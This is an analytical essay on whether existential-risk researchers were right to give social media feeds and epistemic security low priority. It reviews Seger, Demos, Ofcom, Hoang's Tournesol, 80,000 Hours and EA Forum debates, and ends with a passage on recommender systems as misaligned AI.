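A skeptic could accept all of this and still ask why the matter is urgent, if public knowledge is no worse than it was. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, gave an answer that does not depend on decline. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) She wrote that the present state of epistemic security need not be particularly dire, and that the threats to it need not get much worse. Her concern was a rising threshold, meaning the level of epistemic security that a society needs in order to prepare for its crises and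 respond to them. With the steps that her conclusion requires written out, the argument runs:

1. A society can deal with a given crisis only if its epistemic security is above some threshold.
2. The threshold is rising, because the crises that societies face are getting harder.
3. Actual epistemic security is not rising as fast.
4. So a society that coped with past crises may fail in a future one, even if public knowledge has stayed the same or improved.
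5. In a global catastrophe, such a failure could cost an enormous number of lives, and people can do something to prevent it.
6. Epistemic security should therefore be a priority for people who work on global catastrophic risks.

An epidemic makes a good test because it has a calculable threshold. Suppose that each infected person would infect *R* others if nobody took precautions, and that a precaution completely protects everyone who takes it. If a share *s* of people take it, each case infects *R*(1 − *s*) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which happens when *s* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*.

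The share of people who take the precaution depends on what they hear and believe. *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative account of the conference where Seger presented her paper, lists her three features of epistemic security: whether people can get the information, how safe the information environment is, and how well recipients tell good information from bad. In a hypothetical country, good advice reaches 95 percent of people. Of those, 90 percent avoid any falsehood that would displace it, and 80 percent of these then recognize the advice as sound and act on it. About 68 percent of the population therefore takes the precaution.

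| Case | *R* | Share needed | Share acting | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past disease | 3 | 67% | 68% | Shrinks |
| More contagious disease, same public | 5 | 80% | 68% | Grows |
| More contagious disease, better-informed public | 5 | 80% | 77% | Grows |
| More contagious disease, same public, cleaner indoor air | 2.5 | 60% | 68% | Shrinks |

The second row illustrates Seger's argument, since the country fails even though the public is exactly as sensible as before. In the third row, the share of recipients who act on good advice has risen from 80 to 90 percent, and the country still falls short. The argument is therefore coherent, and pointing out that people are better informed than their grandparents would not refute it.

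The last row shows why premise 2 is the weakest. Filters and ventilation that halve the spread of the disease lower the threshold without changing anybody's mind. Technology has often done this, and Seger's examples of progress include vaccines and the deflection of asteroids. Astronomers and a space agency could divert an asteroid even if half the public refused to believe in it. The threshold rises only for dangers that grow faster than the technical means of dealing with them and whose solution still needs many people to cooperate. An engineered pandemic may well be one of these. To establish premise 2 in general, someone would have to show what past crises required of the public and that the requirement has gone up.

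Premise 1 also fits some dangers better than others. An epidemic either grows or shrinks, and a few percentage points can determine which. Climate change has no single comparable threshold, and each additional country or company that cuts its emissions helps somewhat.

Some supporters go further than Seger. In SERI's account of the conference, SERI researcher Trond Undheim called epistemic security a "fix all" strategy and suggested that large investments in it might therefore make sense. But epistemic security can't fix everything, since a public that believes every true warning can still lack a vaccine. Ord was nervous about risk factors because of the same breadth that attracted Undheim. The step from 5 to 6 also requires a comparison with other uses of the same people and money, and defenders of the field's old priorities object most at this point.

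### From feeds to catastrophes

Seger's argument concerns societies as a whole and does not depend on feeds. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, tried to connect feeds to existential risk. Benjamin Bucknall was an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam charity, when he wrote the paper with Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who runs a University of Connecticut laboratory that studies threats to the information ecosystem. They thought that existential-risk researchers had concentrated on AI systems that did not exist yet, while critics of existing AI rarely asked whether it could contribute to an existential catastrophe. They hypothesized that its documented harms could contribute to one by making other dangers worse.

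They began with advertising, which gives companies a reason to rank posts by engagement and so to favor emotional and often angry material. Users sort into like-minded groups and grow more hostile to outsiders. Hostile groups pass on more misinformation, foreign governments exploit them, and that deepens the hostility. From there, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew three routes to catastrophe:

- **Politics:** Polarized voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise, so legislatures struggle to pass laws against any serious danger. Badly informed voters are also easier to manipulate, which wears away their trust in democratic institutions.
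- **Pandemics:** Quarantine, masks and vaccination work only if most people go along with them, and people who have read conspiracy theories about the disease are less likely to.
- **Climate change:** Cuts in emissions require the public and politicians to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it, and misleading posts delay that agreement.

They put these routes on a graph, with AI on the left, its effects on society in the middle and six sources of existential risk on the right, among them nuclear weapons, pandemics and a permanent repressive regime. Colored lines show how one thing might lead to another. The graph links social media to pandemics, environmental risk and a box of general risk factors such as "compromised political decision-making". They also write in one passage that public confusion could worsen the danger of nuclear war, but on the graph the path to nuclear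 weapons runs through tension between states, not directly from social media.

The graph is useful because it breaks a vague worry into links that researchers can test separately. The political route requires at least four: that ranking increases hostility, that hostile voters make legislators stubborn, that stubborn legislators fail to pass a law, and that the law would have prevented a catastrophe. If any link is weak, the whole effect is small. Researchers have since done a good deal of experimental work on the first link, and the results have been less alarming than Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen assumed.

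They did not quantify the links in their graph, left out AI's benefits, and called any comparison drawn from the graph "speculative at best". They tentatively thought that AI's effects on relations between states deserved more attention than social media, because tension between states could worsen five of the six risks. Someone who accepted their reasoning might therefore have studied the arms race between the United States and China instead of Facebook. They also mentioned scholars who go further and count threats to the information ecosystem as an existential risk in their own right, because these might end in a world where truth has lost its meaning.

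### Recommenders and the gravest problems

In 2020, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science communicator in Lausanne, argued that aligning existing recommender systems should be the top priority for effective altruists, including those who mainly worried about far more advanced AI. A feed could do harm even if everything in it was true, because people can act only on problems they have heard about, and recommender systems decide much of what they hear. By his figures, users watched about a billion hours of YouTube a day, and about 70 percent of that came from recommendations. The system chose videos for engagement, so a grave but dull problem could stay obscure even when someone had made an excellent video about it.

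By those figures, recommendations filled about 700 million hours a day. Moving a thousandth of that time to a neglected danger would give it 700,000 hours of attention a day, far more than any charity could buy. Hoang's examples included factory farming and charities that prevent malaria. He cared most about existential risk, and hoped better recommendations would interest more scientists, engineers and politicians in the safety of advanced AI.

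Hoang's numerical estimate was weaker. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, although a vaccine existed. He supposed that exposure to better information might have prevented a tenth of those deaths, which he described as tens of thousands of lives. A tenth is 14,000, and that fraction was a guess. Many of the children who died lived in countries where vaccination services barely reached them, so a better video feed would have done little to help them.

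One reader replied that Hoang had shown the work was worthwhile, but not that it was better than other work. Hoang answered by citing Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, arguing that if such a slight change to the feed had altered users' behavior within a week, a complete redesign could do much more. That may be true, but the effect in that experiment was tiny, and changing which words a user chooses is very different from changing whether they vaccinate a child.

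Hoang and others later built an alternative. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a website that asks volunteers to compare videos and judge which ones deserve wide recommendation. Volunteers also rate qualities such as "reliable and not misleading" and "important and actionable". The second rating is based on Hoang's argument. The project draws on methods that limit the influence of malicious contributors, so that a group with many fake accounts cannot simply vote its own videos to the top. Such methods cannot settle who should decide what is important, and YouTube has no obligation to use the volunteers' ratings and comparisons.

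### Seger's move to Demos

After the 2020 project, Seger joined the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. CSER's *Elizabeth Seger* says she aimed to find out there whether AI's threats to public knowledge create or worsen paths to existential risk. She then moved to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London. The podcast Futurized, which interviewed her, introduced her as the director of Demos's digital policy hub. At Demos she was writing for the British government, and her work changed to suit that audience.

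In *Epistemic security 2029* (November 2024), Demos described the flow of news and facts to the public as a supply chain with four weak points: the move of communication online, the decline of news organizations, foreign influence, and gaps in regulation. It asked the government to analyze the threats afresh, decide clearly who in government was responsible, introduce new regulation, support domestic media, and better protect elections and candidates.

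A longer report followed in January 2026. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, worked with five co-authors and with a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute. They returned to the method of 2020. In September 2025, they had gathered 30 experts from industry, universities and government to work through four invented crises. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack and deepfakes blame a minority for it. In another, AI corrupts so many digital records that courts can no longer rely on evidence. In a third, a foreign technology power uses its control of Britain's digital infrastructure as a weapon. The fourth is a bank run, and Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, described how it unfolds:

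1. Over a long period, agents of a hostile state spread exaggerated but believable stories about the weakness of British banks, with the help of online trolls.
2. Small thefts from bank accounts come to light. The thefts are real. The agents present them as proof of a cover-up, and official reassurances stop working.
3. Fear spreads through social media and messaging apps, along with deepfakes of financial experts whom the public trusts.
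4. Customers rush to withdraw or transfer their money. The banks' systems slow down and fail, which looks like further evidence that the money has gone.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury. The public takes this as confirmation that the banks are collapsing, and the panic feeds itself.

The scenario is more persuasive than one built only on lies because several of the alarming facts are true by the time people hear them. Seger gives precedents for the individual steps. In 2019, a WhatsApp rumor that Metro Bank was in trouble led customers to withdraw money. The bank was solvent, but its share price had fallen, which made the rumor believable. Fraudsters have used deepfakes of Martin Lewis, a well-known British personal finance adviser, and one victim lost £76,000 to a nonexistent investment fund. Only 43 percent of Britons consider their government trustworthy.

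The Metro Bank case also weakens the argument somewhat. It matches step 3 and the beginning of step 4, but the sequence then stopped, even though nobody had rebuilt the country's information system. Seger says the full disaster has not happened because the right combination of factors has not yet come together. That may be true, but someone could give the same explanation for a scenario that was never going to happen.

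She also reports that earlier exercises of this kind anticipated the communication failures of the COVID-19 pandemic and events like the riots after the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. According to distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a newsletter that discussed the new report, a 2018 scenario involved a pandemic with disinformation about its origin. That deserves some credit, and it means that people in the field were working on the problem at least two years before they published at length. However, it is weak evidence of foresight, because a pandemic was on almost every list of global dangers, and the 2020 study also included ethnic cleansing and a public unable to recognize truth at all. With six such varied scenarios, one or two were likely to resemble real events eventually.

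The experts agreed on seven areas for government action:

- local and regional news
- media literacy
- ways to verify where content and data came from
- cybersecurity
- the management of risks from AI
- crisis plans for online platforms
- better preparation within government and its regulators

These recommendations focus less on punishing falsehood than those of 2020 did, and more on news organizations and infrastructure. They also focus less on human extinction. A British bank run would be terrible for Britain, but it would not be a global catastrophic risk, let alone an existential one. The case for epistemic security has become more practical, and it now depends less on the claim that existential-risk researchers in particular should have made it.

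### What governments have taken up

There is clear evidence that British officials know of this work, but much less that it has changed policy. In May 2025, a parliamentary question asked whether the government's Defending Democracy Taskforce had assessed the implications of Demos's 2024 paper. Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) records the minister Dan Jarvis's reply that his officials had been in touch with Demos to learn more. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 named disinformation as a leading threat, but RUSI's *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency* complained that no institution existed to match the threat. The term "epistemic security" also appears in international guidance, since GFMD's *Epistemic security* is part of a toolkit for the OECD's principles on support for the media.

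The closest match to a Demos proposal is the *Crisis response protocol* (2026) from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In June 2026 Ofcom decided that some platforms should prepare a written plan for crises, assign a dedicated team when a crisis begins, and review their performance afterwards. This covers large platforms with at least a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or foreign interference, and smaller ones with a high risk. The large platforms should also give the police a direct line to them. When Ofcom announced the decision, the measures still had to go through Parliament.

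Ofcom's *Southport evaluation letter to Secretary of State and assessment records* (2026) dates the start of the work to October 23, 2024, the day after the regulator wrote to the government about how platforms had handled the riots. Demos's paper came out five weeks later, so it can't have prompted the work. Demos's reports may have contributed to the idea, but the riots seem to have mattered more than any research.

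Demos also thinks the work is unfinished. Perry (2026), writing as interim head of its digital program, argued in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* that Keir Starmer's outgoing government had recognized the problem but had not responded on the scale it required. She wanted the next government to add information crises to Britain's official emergency planning and to make the platforms' crisis plans compulsory. Under present law, a company can ignore Ofcom's recommended measures if it meets its legal duties in some other way.

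The plans would also not cover much of the content that drives the bank run. They apply to illegal content and certain content harmful to children. According to Westminster Brief, a minister confirmed in July 2026 that the Online Safety Act covers misinformation only when it is illegal. The hostile state's posts might qualify as foreign interference, but the worried customers who bring down the bank break no law when they tell their relatives to empty their accounts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Ofcom to make the plans cover more types of content.

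### Security and censorship

A wider range would strengthen the oldest objection to this program. Governments associate security with enemies and emergencies, and they claim special powers to deal with both. If they treat public knowledge as a security matter, they may claim the power to decide what the public can read. This danger was real when Seger and her colleagues published their study in 2020. In March of that year, Hungary had made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread false or distorted claims that hindered the fight against the pandemic.

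Well-meaning officials can also be wrong. CSER's account of the 2020 study lists the effectiveness of face coverings and the origin of the virus as subjects of harmful misinformation. Early in 2020, health authorities in several countries told the public not to wear masks, then reversed the advice within months. Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May, when scientists and the US government were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. Penalties for contradicting the official view would have punished some people who turned out to be right, or at least reasonable.

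The best reply is that epistemic security, by definition, protects the processes by which a society finds things out, and a censor damages those processes. CSER lists the "muzzling of important information sources" alongside inaccurate information as a cause of the slow response to COVID-19. By that standard, Hungary's law was itself an attack on epistemic security. Most of the 2020 recommendations would also add information or expertise without removing anything, and none of the seven areas of 2026 is a penalty for false speech. Seger has discussed the possible harms of treating knowledge as a security matter, including on the *Futurized* podcast.

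This answers the charge that the idea is censorship under another name. It does less to prevent officials from misusing the idea, because a minister can borrow the phrase without accepting its definition. Even the milder proposals involve some of the same power, because whoever certifies responsible sources can refuse to certify a troublesome newspaper. Ofcom limited the danger by confining its plans mainly to content that was already illegal. It still accepted, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) noted, that quick decisions in a crisis might lead platforms to make more mistakes about what to remove, but it judged this risk proportionate to the threat to public safety.

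A crisis plan therefore has to either leave most lawful rumors alone or give someone authority over lawful speech. Local news largely removes the need for that choice. After the Southport attack, officials released information slowly, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. Reporters on the spot might have published facts sooner, without anyone having to decide what other people were allowed to say.

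## The view that low priority was sound

People can think social media is harmful and still believe that existential-risk researchers were right not to work on it. The field was small, and any researcher who took up news feeds in 2015 would have had less time for engineered viruses or advanced AI. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and nobody has offered a comparable figure for news feeds. Defenders of the old priorities also make three independent claims: the harm from feeds falls well short of extinction, plenty of other people are working on it, and the evidence for it is mixed.

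### What 80,000 Hours concluded

The closest thing to an official statement of this view is 80,000 Hours' *Preventing the spread of false ideas on social media*, a short profile in its guide to the world's problems. 80,000 Hours rates the problem "Sometimes recommended", a middling grade. It would love to see more people work on the problem, but thinks they might do even more good in one of its top priority areas.

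The profile begins with reasons for concern that largely match Seger's. Voters might form false beliefs that are hard to change, which could damage policy for a long time, and a public that lacks "epistemic security" might ignore sound advice in a pandemic. 80,000 Hours therefore accepts that Seger's mechanism is plausible, and disagrees with her mainly about how much priority the problem deserves.

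80,000 Hours gives the problem a modest rating partly because social media companies already have policies on misinformation and are better placed than outsiders to act, though it calls them "questionably incentivised". It adds that prominent academics have taken up the subject, which is openly political and constantly in the news, so one more person would probably add little. It also considers the evidence mixed on whether social media drives inaccurate views. Its reading list includes an interview with Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks people are much less gullible than others fear, and a post by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggesting that social media is not an important source of polarization.

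The profile lists the effect on the long-term future as a question that needs research, and does not argue that the harm falls short of existential. 80,000 Hours also admits that it hasn't looked into the problem much, and labels the profile's depth "Exploratory". The rating is therefore weak evidence that the problem is small, though a quick judgment is reasonable for an advice service that has to say something about dozens of problems.

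### Is the harm existential?

The argument about extinction took place mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum. On September 9, 2020, Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that 38 million households watched in its first 28 days. Its best-known speaker was Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. He leads the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against addictive and divisive products. Six days after the release, Grimes (2020), in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, reported that Harris believed they were and invited effective altruists to discuss it. Grimes suggested that the algorithms might fit the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

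Pablo Stafforini, who had read a summary of the film but not seen it, thought many of the effects in the summary were terrible, and they were part of the reason he barely used social media. But addiction, teenage suicide and conspiracy theories did not seem to him to be existential risks. He could think of one possible route to existential catastrophe, in which surveillance by large technology companies led to an irreversible global dystopia, and he asked whether the film had described any others.

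Grimes answered that disinformation spreads six times faster than the truth, which makes it harder for a democracy to reach consensus. He expected the coming US election to show this in how many people accepted the result. That was a good prediction, as most Republicans later told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately, and in January 2021 a mob stormed the Capitol. But the sitting president was telling them that the election had been stolen, and they would have heard him even without a ranked feed.

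The "six times" figure is also weaker support than it looks. It probably comes from the Twitter study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, who found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Their data ran from 2006 to 2017, and Twitter did not start ranking its timeline until 2016, so most of the falsehoods in the study spread because people chose to retweet them, with little algorithmic promotion.

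Stefan Schubert, who studied the psychology of effective altruism, replied with links to papers suggesting that people had exaggerated the dangers of fake news and echo chambers, though he said he did not know the literature well. Another commenter, Halstead, asked for evidence on whether citizens knew more or less than before social media. Grimes cited the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey that showed a widening gap in trust in institutions between a well-educated, high-earning 17 percent of the population and everyone else. He wasn't sure this answered the question. It didn't, because people can lose trust in a government without knowing any less about it.

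Lê-Nguyên Hoang, who had argued earlier that year for aligning recommender systems, gave the best reply to Stafforini the next day. Citing Ord, he said that recommender systems were major risk factors because they direct the attention of billions of people. If a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 broke out while everyone was focused on political scandals, the response would suffer.

This reply works against the claim that feeds are excluded by definition, since great power war, Ord's own example, would also usually fall short of extinction. But it does not show that feeds deserved a high rank. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that making feeds perfectly harmless would cut Ord's total by 1 percent. That would remove one chance in 600, more than the one in a thousand that Ord gives for nuclear war.

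Researchers can't make the world's feeds harmless, though, so the priority of this work depends on how much of the risk they could remove. A project that cut the risk from engineered pandemics by 1 percent would lower the chance of existential catastrophe by 1 in 3,000. Work on feeds would have to remove a fifth of the total risk from feeds to do as much good, and three-fifths to match a 1 percent cut in the risk from AI. A few academics with no access to Facebook's software had little prospect of doing either in 2015. Someone who thinks feeds account for a tenth of all existential risk would reach a different answer, but would need to justify that estimate.

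Only James Banks argued at length that feeds might help destroy humanity's potential directly. He imagined algorithms that gradually changed people's preferences until they willingly chose shallow, dependent lives that suited whoever controlled the technology. Since everyone would have consented at each step, nobody would see a reason to resist. Banks was unsure whether this counted as an existential risk. It might if the change were permanent, but he was describing a drift over generations, with social media only the latest stage.

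Other commenters on Grimes's post were more interested in what feeds had in common with advanced AI. The forum's readers seem to have sided with the doubters. Schubert's comment scored 24 and Stafforini's 21, while Hoang's scored 5. Early comments usually get more votes, so the difference in support was probably smaller than these scores suggest.

### Wiblin and Harris

Harris had a chance to make the case himself that December, when he talked with Rob Wiblin for about two and a half hours on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*). Wiblin, then the organization's head of research, said he sympathized with the film's conclusions but did not find its arguments totally convincing.

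Harris was most concerned about the loss of a shared reality. Each user's feed increasingly confirms how they already see the world, so society becomes "3 billion Truman Shows", after the film about a man who doesn't know he lives on a television set. He compared the present to a time when some scientists studied dying coral and others melting glaciers, before a single theory connected them. He called the loss of a shared reality "the issue that is underneath all issues" because a society that cannot agree on anything cannot act on AI, nuclear weapons or climate change.

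Wiblin suggested a mechanism that makes part of this more plausible. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who believes something false about politics pays almost nothing for the mistake. People can therefore choose political beliefs because they are enjoyable, and a feed that supplies enjoyable beliefs will meet little resistance. (Caplan, whose chapter on totalitarianism appeared in the 2008 survey, had made the same argument about voters in a book the year before.)

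But Wiblin also worried about moral panics. People had once feared that arcade games such as Pac-Man would make children violent, and that bicycles would corrupt people's values by letting them travel to other towns. Harris replied that many of the old fears were partly right, and that television, for example, had left people more isolated. He thought social media differed in scale because it had three billion users. In *The Social Dilemma* he had claimed that nobody ever said such things about the bicycle. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panic Mongers Have Pivoted to AI* called that claim ahistorical.

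Past panics are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't prove a new fear wrong, because new media have sometimes been as dangerous as people feared. The introduction to the Wiblin and Harris episode mentions historians who think that the printing press probably contributed to Europe's religious wars and that radio helped Hitler and Stalin keep power.

Wiblin's other objections were harder to answer. He suspected that critics were comparing social media with an ideal world in which everyone reads Wikipedia and reflects calmly. He added that his own friends and colleagues mostly shared his politics, that tabloids had sold sensational stories for centuries, and that television producers had long used cliffhangers to keep people watching. Harris replied that text makes credibility easy to fake, for example with an invented local newspaper. This is true, but swindlers could print convincing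 fake newspapers long before Facebook, and Harris offered no measurements showing that people were worse informed than before.

Two comparisons suggested that ranked feeds were at most part of the problem. WhatsApp, a messaging service that Wiblin called "kind of like a control group", has no ranked feed, yet false rumors on it had led to killings in India. Australians used the same social media as Americans without becoming nearly as hostile to one another. Harris answered that many Indian users were new to the internet and easily misled, and that a feedback loop does damage sooner in a country that is already divided. Both explanations are reasonable, but they imply that ranked feeds are one cause among several, and perhaps not the main one.

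Harris's figures had gaps too. He said YouTube had recommended videos by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 15 billion times. When Wiblin asked how many recommendations YouTube made in total, Harris had no number, and said that even a tiny fraction of a billion hours a day was a lot. His best evidence was an internal Facebook finding, leaked to *The Wall Street Journal*, that 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups were due to the company's own recommendations. This shows that Facebook was helping extremists to recruit, but not how many of those people would have found such a group anyway.

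Wiblin and Harris agreed that nobody outside the companies could tell how large the harm was. Harris compared the situation to a world in which Exxon owned all the stations that measure carbon dioxide. They also agreed that possible remedies needed much more study. After the interview, Wiblin told listeners that there might be an "awful lot of good" to do in this area, but that he would investigate the evidence before making a career of it.

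### Crowding before and after 2016

The claim that many others already work on the problem is much better as career advice in 2020 than as a defense of the field's record. In October 2017, Facebook announced that it would double its safety and security staff to 20,000. Universities, newspapers and legislatures had also taken up the subject by then, so one more philosopher would have made little difference. But before 2016, a philosopher who wanted to study social media feeds would have had very few colleagues.

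The scoring method described earlier shows how much this could matter. If the world had spent $10 million on the problem in 2012 and $1 billion in 2020 (both figures are invented), the neglectedness score would have fallen from 8 to 4. With scale and solvability unchanged, an extra person in 2012 would have done a hundred times as much good as one in 2020. By this calculation, social media was a poor choice after 2016 but looks like a missed opportunity before then.

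The problems were probably harder to solve early on, which partly supports the view that low priority was sound. Harris told Wiblin that he and his colleagues had been warning about them for six to eight years before YouTube cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories. Few other people were working on the problems at first, but the companies had little reason to listen to critics. Someone who started in 2012 might have made no progress for most of a decade, or might have had good proposals ready when the scandals came.

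Even in 2020, when thousands of people were studying or removing false posts, very few were asking whether bad public information raises the risk of human extinction. Governments and universities were already spending heavily on infectious disease and climate change when existential-risk researchers took up those subjects, so the researchers concentrated on the extreme cases that others left out. They could have done the same with social media.

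So the reply to the neglectedness argument succeeds for the years before 2016, and partly for the years after. Another problem with using the argument to defend the record is that there is little sign anyone chose the low priority for these reasons, even if it was correct. The profile, the forum thread and the interview all date from 2020 or later, and none of the main surveys before 2016 considered social media and rejected it as too crowded.

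### Weak evidence and uncertain remedies

Ivan Vendrov, who co-wrote the forum's 2019 proposal for work on recommender systems, later called the evidence for specific problems with them "quite weak and speculative". He regretted featuring those problems so prominently, though he did not think his case depended on them. He still believed that some changes, such as training a feed on what users endorse after reflection or letting outside researchers examine how it works, would do good in most circumstances.

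A critic in that discussion replied that without a clearly identified problem, nobody can be confident that a change will help. A feed trained on users' considered judgments might drop everything that was merely fun, and people would stop using it. If users could ask a feed for whatever they wanted, some would ask for proof that their opponents were awful. Publishing how the system works might cause such bad publicity that the company would scrap it, leaving users with nothing. The critic also wondered why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff, unless the pursuit of profit was keeping the companies from doing what was good for people. 80,000 Hours had already suggested an answer with its phrase "questionably incentivised", but identifying a conflict of interest is not enough to determine which change to make.

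The usual reply to the point about evidence is that a field that has not looked for a danger cannot infer that there is little to find. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that feeds are a serious risk factor, and that a thorough investigation would uncover this four times out of five if it were true, and would never raise a false alarm. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent:

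(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If nobody investigates, it stays at 10 percent. Before 2016 the field was in that second position, so the reply succeeds for those years.

This argument is less effective against the field's position in 2020. Existential-risk researchers had done little work on the subject, but social scientists had done a good deal, and the skeptics were citing it. Wiblin, for example, recalled that around 2015 and 2016 he felt social media was making him unhappy, and he shared several early studies that linked heavy use to depression and anxiety. As better research arrived, the estimated effects seemed to shrink towards zero or become inconsistent, and he wondered whether he had "jumped the gun". Most of this work measured mood, beliefs or polarization. Hardly any of it tested the later steps from a misinformed public to a catastrophe, so a fair reader in 2020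 could lower their estimate somewhat, but not to 2 percent.

### The question in 2024

In 2024, a writer on LessWrong argued that people concerned about AI were probably "dropping the ball" on recommender systems. The writer thought feeds could damage democracy in the countries building advanced AI, speed up an AI race by raising international tension, and keep the public from hearing about the dangers, a problem the writer called "mute news". One example was a major United Nations climate report that, according to the writer, got no visibility because it came out as the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris. That was an exaggeration, since the report made front pages around the world.

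The post's treatment of neglectedness was more persuasive. The author knew of only one nonprofit working on YouTube's algorithm, Hoang's Tournesol, but added in a footnote that the Mozilla Foundation might also count. Eight years after the 2016 votes, many people were working on "misinformation", but almost no independent groups were trying to improve YouTube's ranking system. However, a commenter pointed out that Tournesol was struggling to grow even though its software was fairly mature, so the problem may have stayed neglected because outsiders had found no way to make progress on it.

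The author also conceded much on urgency, recommending the work mainly to people who thought superintelligent AI was more than ten years away. Many LessWrong readers expected it sooner. To readers who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, the author argued that society would still be worth improving in the other 80 percent of cases. That is a good reason to want better feeds, but it is not an argument that feeds endanger humanity's survival.

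The post attracted little attention. Several commenters liked it and suggested warning labels for addictive feeds, ranking systems that users could edit, or help for the understaffed European officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. One was surprised that so few people had responded, and asked to hear from anyone who thought the subject was "a complete distraction". The closest anyone came to answering was to ask what the rationalist and effective altruist communities could do that Harris and other campaigners had not already done. A copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum still had no comments in early 2025.

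## The view that feeds mattered as an early case of misaligned AI

Some AI safety researchers thought feeds deserved study even if they posed little danger to civilization. They saw recommender systems as powerful AI that billions of people already used and that was pursuing the wrong goal. Engineers could not measure what people value, so they trained the systems on clicks and viewing time. Anyone who worried that a far more capable AI might one day pursue a badly chosen goal could study a small version of that failure in an existing product.

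The companies had sensible reasons for their choices. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), early recommenders mostly looked for items related to a user's searches. Ranking by clicks then rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time better indicated that people found a video worth finishing. Behavioral data was also plentiful and recorded what users did rather than what they said.

People sometimes wish they wanted different things. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that someone may watch a video because they prefer it or only because it caught their eye. A system that records the view cannot distinguish the two cases, and it then recommends more of the same. In one experiment the paper cites, 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own digital use and kept them through the final weeks, even without a reward, so screen time is a poor measure of what they wanted.

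### The 2019 estimate

In May 2019 Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, tried to calculate how much good it would do to make feeds show people what they would choose with more information and more time to think. Under their proposal, a user might tell the feed that she wanted to get fit, for example, or receive a monthly summary of her viewing and set how much of it should be politics.

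Their estimate of the direct harm has three steps:

1. People spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook, more than a billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix. Vendrov and Nixon used a total of 2.4 billion.
2. That is 100 million days of human time every day, or 100 million years every year.
3. If bad recommendations make that time 1 percent worse, the loss is a million quality-adjusted life years a year. One such unit is a year of life in full health.

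Vendrov and Nixon thought the benefit to AI alignment was larger. Feeds and advanced AI share several technical problems, such as learning what people want from limited feedback and resisting manipulation. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack feeds, so feeds are a harsher test than any a laboratory could arrange. Vendrov and Nixon borrowed two estimates from 80,000 Hours, that the risk from AI is equivalent to losing 3 billion life years a year and that doubling the effort against this risk would reduce it by about 1 percent. They guessed that aligning feeds would solve 1 to 10 percent of the alignment problem, and so put the reduction in AI risk at 0.01 to 0.1 percent.

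Converted to the 80,000 Hours scale, on which two more points mean ten times as much, the estimate looked like this:

| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm to users | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Benefit to AI alignment | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

On the same scale, climate change scored 20 and AI risk 27.

The neglectedness scores are identical, so the difference between the rows comes from the other two columns. The seven-point gap in scale comes almost entirely from the borrowed figure of 3 billion life years, and most of it would disappear for a reader who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The solvability scores don't match the text. If AI risk scores 15 for scale and 8 for neglectedness, its total of 27 leaves 4 for solvability, which must correspond to the 1 percent reduction. A tenth of that reduction should score 2 and a hundredth should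 score 0, so the range in the second row should be 0–2.

Cutting a loss of 3 billion life years a year by 0.01 to 0.1 percent would save between 300,000 and 3 million life years a year. Vendrov and Nixon also wrote that doubling the direct effort would probably solve a large fraction of the million-life-year problem, perhaps all of it. By their own inputs, the benefit from AI alignment is about the same size as the direct benefit.

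The guess of 1 percent matters just as much to the direct case. They said the true harm to users could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller, which would move the score by four points either way. They could also imagine aligning feeds solving anywhere from 0.1 to 90 percent of the alignment problem. Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

Their view of the industry was another source of doubt. They expected companies to invest heavily once somebody proved that an aligned feed was practical and profitable, much as Google had invested in image recognition after outside researchers made a breakthrough. Outsiders could therefore only make this happen sooner. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would bring it forward by three years, but if the companies already had enough researchers, the extra work would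 achieve nothing. They thought there was about a 30 percent chance that this view of the industry was badly wrong.

They also worried about doing harm. A pleasant and trustworthy feed might persuade the public that AI in general was safe. Software that can reduce anger could also be used to increase it. A feed that filtered out distressing posts might suppress justified anger, for instance about a genocide.

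### Shah's objections

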